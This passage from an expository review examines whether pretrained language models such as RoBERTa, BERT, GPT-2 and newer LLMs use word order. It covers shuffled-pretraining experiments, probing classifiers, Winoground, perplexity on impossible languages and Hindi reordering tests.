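They took word representations from the models that Sinha and colleagues had released and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. The classifier was right 65 to 72% of the time with the fully shuffled model's representations, depending on the number of training examples, about 81% with the natural model's, and about 50%, or chance, with the position-free model's.

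The classifier didn't need the model to have learned anything about English word order, because the position embeddings already encode where each word stands. The result shows only that the shuffled model had learned to represent positions as an ordered sequence and to retain each word's position. That is still surprising for a model trained on random arrangements, and Ravishankar and colleagues found three possible sources of this ability.

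RoBERTa splits many words into smaller pieces, so that "moonflowers" might become "moon" and "flowers". Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before this splitting, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. A model can learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions are related.

Some original neighbours also stay together by chance. A random shuffle preserves, on average, about one pair of neighbours per sentence, whatever its length. That is one pair in 19 for a 20-word sentence and one in four for a five-word sentence. The shuffled *Datura* sentence above preserves two, "species of" and "seeds and".

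Sentence length is a subtler clue to position in shuffled text. Some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", are more common in short sentences, and only long sentences reach the higher positions. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by training small models on random words. The position embeddings developed a regular pattern when the words for short and long sentences came from different vocabularies, but not when all the words came from the same distribution.

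The reply shows that the shuffled text still carried some information about word order, a narrower point than its title suggests. It doesn't show how much accuracy on MNLI or PAWS would fall without that information in the pretraining text, because its small models were not suitable for fine-tuning.

Sinha and colleagues had already considered whether their models could reconstruct the original sentences. They had used the same random seed throughout, so all sentences of the same length were rearranged in the same way, and a model might have learned to reverse this. So they trained another model with varied seeds, and it did no worse, scoring 82.9% on MNLI and 92.0% on PAWS. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the seed changed for each sentence or only for each fifth of the corpus, which would be a weaker check. Either way, varying the seed leaves the pieces of each word together and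 does not remove the other clues to the original order.

They also argued that reconstruction would not amount to knowing syntax. From the words "dog", "man" and "bit", a model could infer that the dog probably bit the man, but it would need grammar to recognise a sentence in which the man bit the dog. As they put it, syntax is about the actual order, not the most likely one. The reply doesn't really contradict this, because a model can learn that neighbouring positions belong together without learning who bit whom.

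### Why position embeddings matter so much

The position-free model's MNLI score counts against the view that distributional information explains most of the success of pretraining. The model learned from normal text, which had the same words in the same passages as the shuffled text, but it scored 19 points below the fully shuffled model and even below the frequency model.

The gap arises partly because RoBERTa takes in up to 512 tokens at a time and, without position embeddings, has no information about which words belong to the same sentence. Sinha and colleagues imitated this by shuffling words across stretches of up to 512 tokens. The resulting model scored 77.6% on MNLI, five points below the one trained on sentences shuffled separately, so mixing words from different sentences accounts for only about a quarter of the gap.

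The training task probably accounts for much of the rest. RoBERTa has to fill in many hidden words at once, and without position embeddings all the gaps in a text look identical, so the model must make the same prediction for each. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, tested this with a simple artificial language for which they could calculate the ideal predictions. With one word hidden, BERT did about equally well with and without position embeddings. As they hid more words, the version without position embeddings fell further behind. The position-free RoBERTa may therefore have done badly because it could hardly learn its training task, so its failure is weak evidence about how useful a bag of words can be.

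In *Word Order and World Knowledge*, Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they tested the same models on analogies like "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA". The shuffled models and even the frequency model did about as well as the natural model, while the position-free model did much worse.

Fine-tuning cannot easily make up for pretraining without position embeddings. Ravishankar and colleagues added position embeddings to the position-free model just before fine-tuning it on five GLUE tasks. Only the MNLI score improved, and adding random noise also raised that score slightly. Apparently, a model can learn word order from fine-tuning examples only if it has already learned to use positions during pretraining, which it can do even from shuffled text.

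Models that predict the next word are different, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) found that such models work nearly as well without position embeddings, probably by estimating how many tokens came before. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) showed that developers can remove the embeddings after pretraining if they then train the model briefly without them.

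Members of the original group later studied what position embeddings encode. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) numbered the words of a sentence from, say, 101 instead of 1, which leaves their order and distances unchanged. Most models became much worse at recognising grammatical sentences, although RoBERTa still did well. This suggests that the others had partly learned to rely on the position numbers themselves.

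### Larger losses on harder tests

Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the released models on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles about what a pronoun or a gap refers to. These are the scores, in percent correct or, where marked, F1, a combined measure of missed and false answers:

| Task | Natural | Shuffled chunks of four | Shuffled single words | No position embeddings |
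|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD, reading comprehension (F1) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WSC, pronoun puzzles | 73.5 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| CommitmentBank, inference (F1) | 88.2 | 87.9 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 77.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| Words in Context, word senses | 67.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| COPA, causes and effects | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
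| MultiRC, reading comprehension (F1) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 52.8 |

On the first six tasks, the fully shuffled model averaged 8.1 points below the natural one, compared with 3.3 on the earlier tests. On WSC it did no better than the position-free model. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, its lead over guessing was less than half the natural model's. The small gap on COPA means less than it seems to, because guessing also gives 50% there and even the natural model did poorly.

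The pronoun puzzles show why order matters here. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," the model has to know who did the explaining to work out that "he" is Sid, and it can't tell that from those words without their order. All the models were fine-tuned on normal sentences, but for these tasks that did not make up for the word order missing from pretraining.

WinoGrande and ReCoRD were also filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from superficial clues. Ravishankar and colleagues take the large losses on these two datasets as a sign that the filtering worked. Shuffling in chunks of four helped only somewhat on ReCoRD. The model trained that way was still nine points behind the one trained on unshuffled text, so the order of a few neighbouring words was not enough.

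## Tests in which word order decides the answer, and what benchmarks measure

When a model gives the same answer after an MNLI pair is shuffled, it may be unable to use word order, or the benchmark pair may be answerable from its words alone. To show that the benchmark rarely requires word order, researchers have to show that the words alone usually determine the answer. To test whether the model can use word order, they need sentences in which the words alone don't help or suggest the wrong answer.

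If the words usually determine the answer regardless of their order, there are two possible reasons. The tests may be too easy because they contain clues that ordinary language lacks, such as those that let classifiers label a hypothesis without seeing the premise. Or understanding English may depend less on word order than most people had assumed, in which case the tests are fairly similar to ordinary English. Sinha and colleagues' results fit both explanations.

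### How often the words are enough

A program can often put the shuffled words of an English sentence back in order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested this with GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word of a text. The program starts with the words in random order, swaps a few stretches of them, and keeps the new order if GPT-2 gives it a higher probability. It stops when further swaps no longer raise the probability.

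They then fine-tuned BERT on normal GLUE examples and tested it on sentences in their normal order, in random order, and in the order that the program had guessed. The scores are percent correct, except for CoLA, where 0 means no relation to human judgements:

| Task | Normal order | Random order | Guessed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| QNLI (does the passage answer the question?) | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
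| RTE (inference) | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

Random word order lowered BERT's score on MNLI by 18.2 points, and guessing the original order recovered 13.9 of them, about three quarters. Guessing recovered all of the loss on RTE and a little under half on film reviews.

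Whitammer and colleagues conclude that the words alone explain about 95% of BERT's accuracy on inference tasks. That figure is somewhat inflated because it includes answers a model would get right by guessing. Counting only accuracy above the guessing rate, the share is still high, at about 91% on MNLI and 86% on film reviews. The MNLI score is also close to the 80.0% that RoBERTa-base reached when fine-tuned and tested on shuffled pairs. Two quite different methods thus suggest that the words alone are enough to classify about 80% of MNLI pairs correctly, and a better method might classify more.

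This is good evidence for the claim about the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the models lack syntax. BERT did much worse when the order was random, and the program could repair the order only because GPT-2 had learned what English sentences look like. Whitammer and colleagues likewise say that the models need word order because they learned from ordered text, even though the order adds little information.

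The program's guesses were not always right, either. Three people compared 250 Wikipedia sentences with the program's reconstructions. For sentences of fewer than 20 words, they rated a little over half of the reconstructions as similar or identical in meaning, and the share dropped sharply for longer ones. In one original, an essay by Mao Zedong furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin. The reconstruction used the same words and was also grammatical, but in it Marx and Lenin's essay furthered Mao's thesis.

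### When the words point the wrong way

Cases in which word order decides the answer are rare in ordinary text, so a model's average score is a poor measure of how it handles them. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) examined them separately in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*. Given only the words "chopped", "chef" and "onion", anyone would guess that the chef did the chopping. To understand "The onion chopped the chef", a reader has to rely on word order instead of that guess.

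The researchers ran sentences through BERT and GPT-2 and collected the models' vectors for 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns. For each layer, they trained a small classifier to tell the two roles apart. They trained another classifier on the word vectors from before the model adds context or position, to find each noun's usual role. They used it to separate test nouns in their expected role, such as a chef who chops, from those in an unexpected one.

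The classifiers did well at every layer on nouns in their expected role. When a noun was in an unexpected role, the early layers mostly reflected its usual role, and the classifiers could recover the actual one only from later layers. Most nouns in ordinary text have their expected role, so an average over all nouns would have hidden this difference.

Context could still have helped without word order, since the other words in a sentence also carry information. The researchers therefore swapped the subject and object in real sentences, which gave pairs with exactly the same words, like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". In the later layers, the classifiers identified the roles in both versions with high accuracy, which they could not have done if BERT and GPT-2 had ignored word order.

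The models might have learned only a crude rule, such as that the earlier noun is the subject. To check this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on sentences whose words they had scrambled locally, moving none more than two places. Nouns in expected roles remained easy to classify, but accuracy on nouns in unexpected roles fell to about chance, so rough position was not enough to identify those roles. The control is imperfect for short sentences, because moving words two places can reverse the order of the nouns. For example, "The chopped onion chef the" is a permitted scramble of the chef sentence.

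Trained classifiers call for some caution because they can learn much of a task themselves, as the parsing probes showed. The swapped pairs rule out the most obvious way to do that here, memorising which nouns tend to be subjects. They do not show that a model uses the information when it answers a question. The result fits McCoy and colleagues' suspicion that BERT failed on HANS because training on MNLI had done little to make it use grammatical information it already had.

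### The same words with different pictures

A benchmark can also be designed so that word order decides the answer. *Winoground* (2022), by Tristan Thrush and colleagues, does this with images. Adina Williams and Douwe Kiela, who had worked on the shuffling studies, were co-authors. Each of its 400 examples has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a model has to match each caption with its picture. In one example, one picture shows a tree in a shopping cart and the other shows a shopping cart in a tree.

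The text score is the share of examples in which the model picks the right caption for both pictures, and the image score is the share in which it picks the right picture for both captions. The group score is the share in which all four choices are right. If a model rates how well each caption fits each picture, an example counts toward the group score only when both correct pairings get higher ratings than both wrong ones. Four random ratings can fall in 24 orders, and 4 of these meet the condition, so guessing gives a group score of 16.7%. People's group score is an estimated 85.5%.

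None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tried in 2022 did much better than chance, but scores have risen a lot since then. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports a group score of 69.75% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with an earlier best of 58.75% for a version of GPT-4 with specially tuned prompts. A model that ignored word order could not tell the two captions apart, so GPT-4.1 must have used word order in most of these examples.

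The same paper reports 91.38% for GPT-4.1 with a method that chooses between the two possible ways of matching the captions to the pictures. This is above the human estimate, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the method relies on each caption belonging to exactly one picture, and a random choice between two matchings is right half the time.

Low scores on Winoground are harder to interpret than high ones because a model may understand the caption but misread the picture. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning about the image and text, so not all of the failures in 2022 were failures to use word order. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, also lists the small number of examples and the narrow range of subjects among Winoground's limitations.

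### Predicting the next word

Most language models today learn by predicting the next word. The usual direct measure of how well they do this is perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each word that actually comes next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were always choosing among 20 equally likely words.

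Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, used perplexity to test a claim by Noam Chomsky and other linguists that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on each of several altered versions of English text. Some versions had each sentence shuffled at random. Others followed a fixed rule, such as rearranging all sentences of the same length in the same way, shuffling within short stretches, reversing part of the sentence, or moving a verb's ending four words to the right.

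GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on normal English and the highest on randomly shuffled English. Perplexity was next highest on the versions with one fixed rearrangement for each sentence length, followed by those with local shuffling, where shuffling within shorter stretches raised it less. GPT-2 evidently benefited from the regularity of a fixed rearrangement, so Sinha and colleagues' extra model with varied random seeds was a useful check.

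Random shuffling was almost certain to produce the highest perplexity. Even a perfect predictor would do badly on randomly shuffled text, because nothing in it indicates which of the remaining words comes next. The high perplexity shows that shuffling made the text less predictable, not that GPT-2 failed to learn a learnable pattern.

The versions with fixed rules are a better test of Chomsky's claim, and the evidence on them is mixed. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and found the natural version easier than nearly all the altered ones. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used nine languages and found the natural version easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Ziv and colleagues made some mild changes, such as swapping the first and third tokens, and split the text into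 tokens differently from Yang and colleagues. Neither study included random shuffling, so their disagreement doesn't affect the result for shuffled text.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the experiment with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They argue that large models can master impossible languages. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on the matching normal text, for five sizes of the model Qwen2.5:

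| Change to the text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the sentence reversed | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Every other token first, then the rest | 13.3% | 12.9% | 12.7% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Fixed rearrangement for each length | 21.8% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 33.6% | 35.2% | 36.7% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

The perplexity gap between normal and shuffled English narrows as models get larger only when the shuffling follows a rule they can learn. When the shuffling is random, the gap widens. From the smallest model to the largest, perplexity fell by 9% on normal English and by 5% on randomly shuffled English.

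This is not purely an effect of size. Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch, while Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models that had already been trained on trillions of tokens of normal text. The Qwen models could use the English they had already learned and only had to learn the rearrangement, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a large model could learn such a language from scratch.

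### Why prediction shows damage that GLUE scores hide

A few words may be enough to choose among MNLI's three labels. Predicting a word means choosing among tens of thousands, and the nearest words in their proper order narrow that choice a great deal. Whitammer and colleagues measured this by hiding the order of the seven tokens before the word GPT-2 had to predict. The model's first guess was right 38.1% of the time with the normal order, but only 14.3% of the time when they averaged its predictions over all 5,040 possible orders.

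When they instead gave more weight to orders to which GPT-2 assigned higher probability, accuracy was 36.3%, almost as high as with the normal order. The true order was the most probable of the 5,040 possible orders in 83% of cases. So the order of recent words matters a lot for prediction, and a model can usually infer it. These figures may be somewhat high, since the test passages came from a recreation of GPT-2's training data.

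Fine-tuning also hides the damage from pretraining on shuffled text, because the model can learn normal word order during fine-tuning, as it does on PAWS. A prediction test without fine-tuning avoids this problem.

Masked language models show the same contrast. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, without fine-tuning. They hid one word in each of about 300 English sentences. Scrambling the other words reduced the share of hidden words guessed correctly from 21.9% to 1.6% for mBERT and from 30.3% to 0.6% for XLM-R. Ettinger's shuffling only halved BERT's accuracy, but it left the sentence with the missing word in order.

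Feldman and colleagues found nearly the same drop in Russian, where XLM-R's score fell from 29.3% to 1.3%. Russian word endings show who did what to whom, so a reader could often recover the basic meaning of a scrambled sentence. The drop therefore can't be due only to losing that information. Much of it probably comes from separating the hidden word from its neighbours, which show whether a noun or a verb is likely to fit. A large drop in prediction scores shows that a model uses word order, but not that it uses word order to understand the sentence.

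### Reordering without changing the meaning

In the 2021 experiments, models often kept their answers even after a sentence had lost its meaning. *Lost in Reordering* (Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead tried to change only the word order and keep the meaning. It used 1,319 school mathematics problems in Hindi, where the parts of a sentence can often change places. Gemini, a Google model, first grouped words that belong together, such as "with Ram". A program then shuffled the groups within each sentence without moving them across conjunctions or punctuation.

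Six open-weight models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, all did worse on the reordered problems. With no worked examples in the prompt, the losses ranged from 3.7 points for Qwen3-30B to 31.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 56.6% to 25.4%. With one worked example, the range narrowed to between 7.6 and 14.6 points.

The reordering did not always preserve the meaning. A Gemini model rated 41.9% of the reordered problems as identical in meaning, 48.7% as slightly distorted but solvable, and 9.4% as impossible to solve. If the impossible problems stayed in the test, they could account for much of the drop in scores. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, fell from 84.0% to 73.6%, and up to about eight of those ten points could come from impossible problems. The rating may have been too strict, though. A human annotator checked 60 problems, 20 from each category, and rated only 9 as impossible.

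Some of the effect is real, since Nhayakkat and colleagues found 65 top-rated Hindi problems that Gemma-2-9B solved in the original order but got wrong after reordering. The most common mistake on the top-rated problems was connecting a number with the wrong person or thing. The researchers also copied the model's internal activations from the original problems into the reordered ones. Copying those for phrases like "three cups of feed" restored the correct answer more often than copying those for any other kind of word.

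On multiple-choice science questions in Hindi, the two models tested lost only 1.9 to 3.9 points. The small loss fits the redundancy argument, since the words of a science question often suggest the answer, while a mathematics problem depends on which number belongs to whom. These results show that a model can depend on familiar word order without being able to use order flexibly, which is a different weakness from ignoring order. They don't show how the strongest current models would do.

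In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared the internal representations of 16 models instead of their answers. The models ranged from BERT-like models and GPT-2 to newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each model, they calculated the distance between its representations of each pair of sentences. They then measured how well these distances agreed between models, with a score of 1 meaning that two models ranked the distances identically.

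The average agreement was 0.47 when both models read the same normal sentences. It fell to 0.44 when one model read paraphrases and to 0.22 when one read the sentences with their words scrambled. A bag-of-words model would show the reverse pattern, since scrambling keeps every word and paraphrasing doesn't. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, but its effect grew in the middle layers. This matches Papadimitriou and colleagues' finding that the early layers mostly reflect the words themselves.

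Scrambled text is also unusual input, and a model may represent it differently for that reason alone. Wu and Khosla made a more specific change by swapping the roles in a sentence, so that one model was given "The president advised the doctor" and the other "The doctor advised the president". Agreement between the models barely fell. The models may still distinguish the two sentences, but the difference is too small to show up in a measure that compares each sentence with hundreds of others on different subjects.
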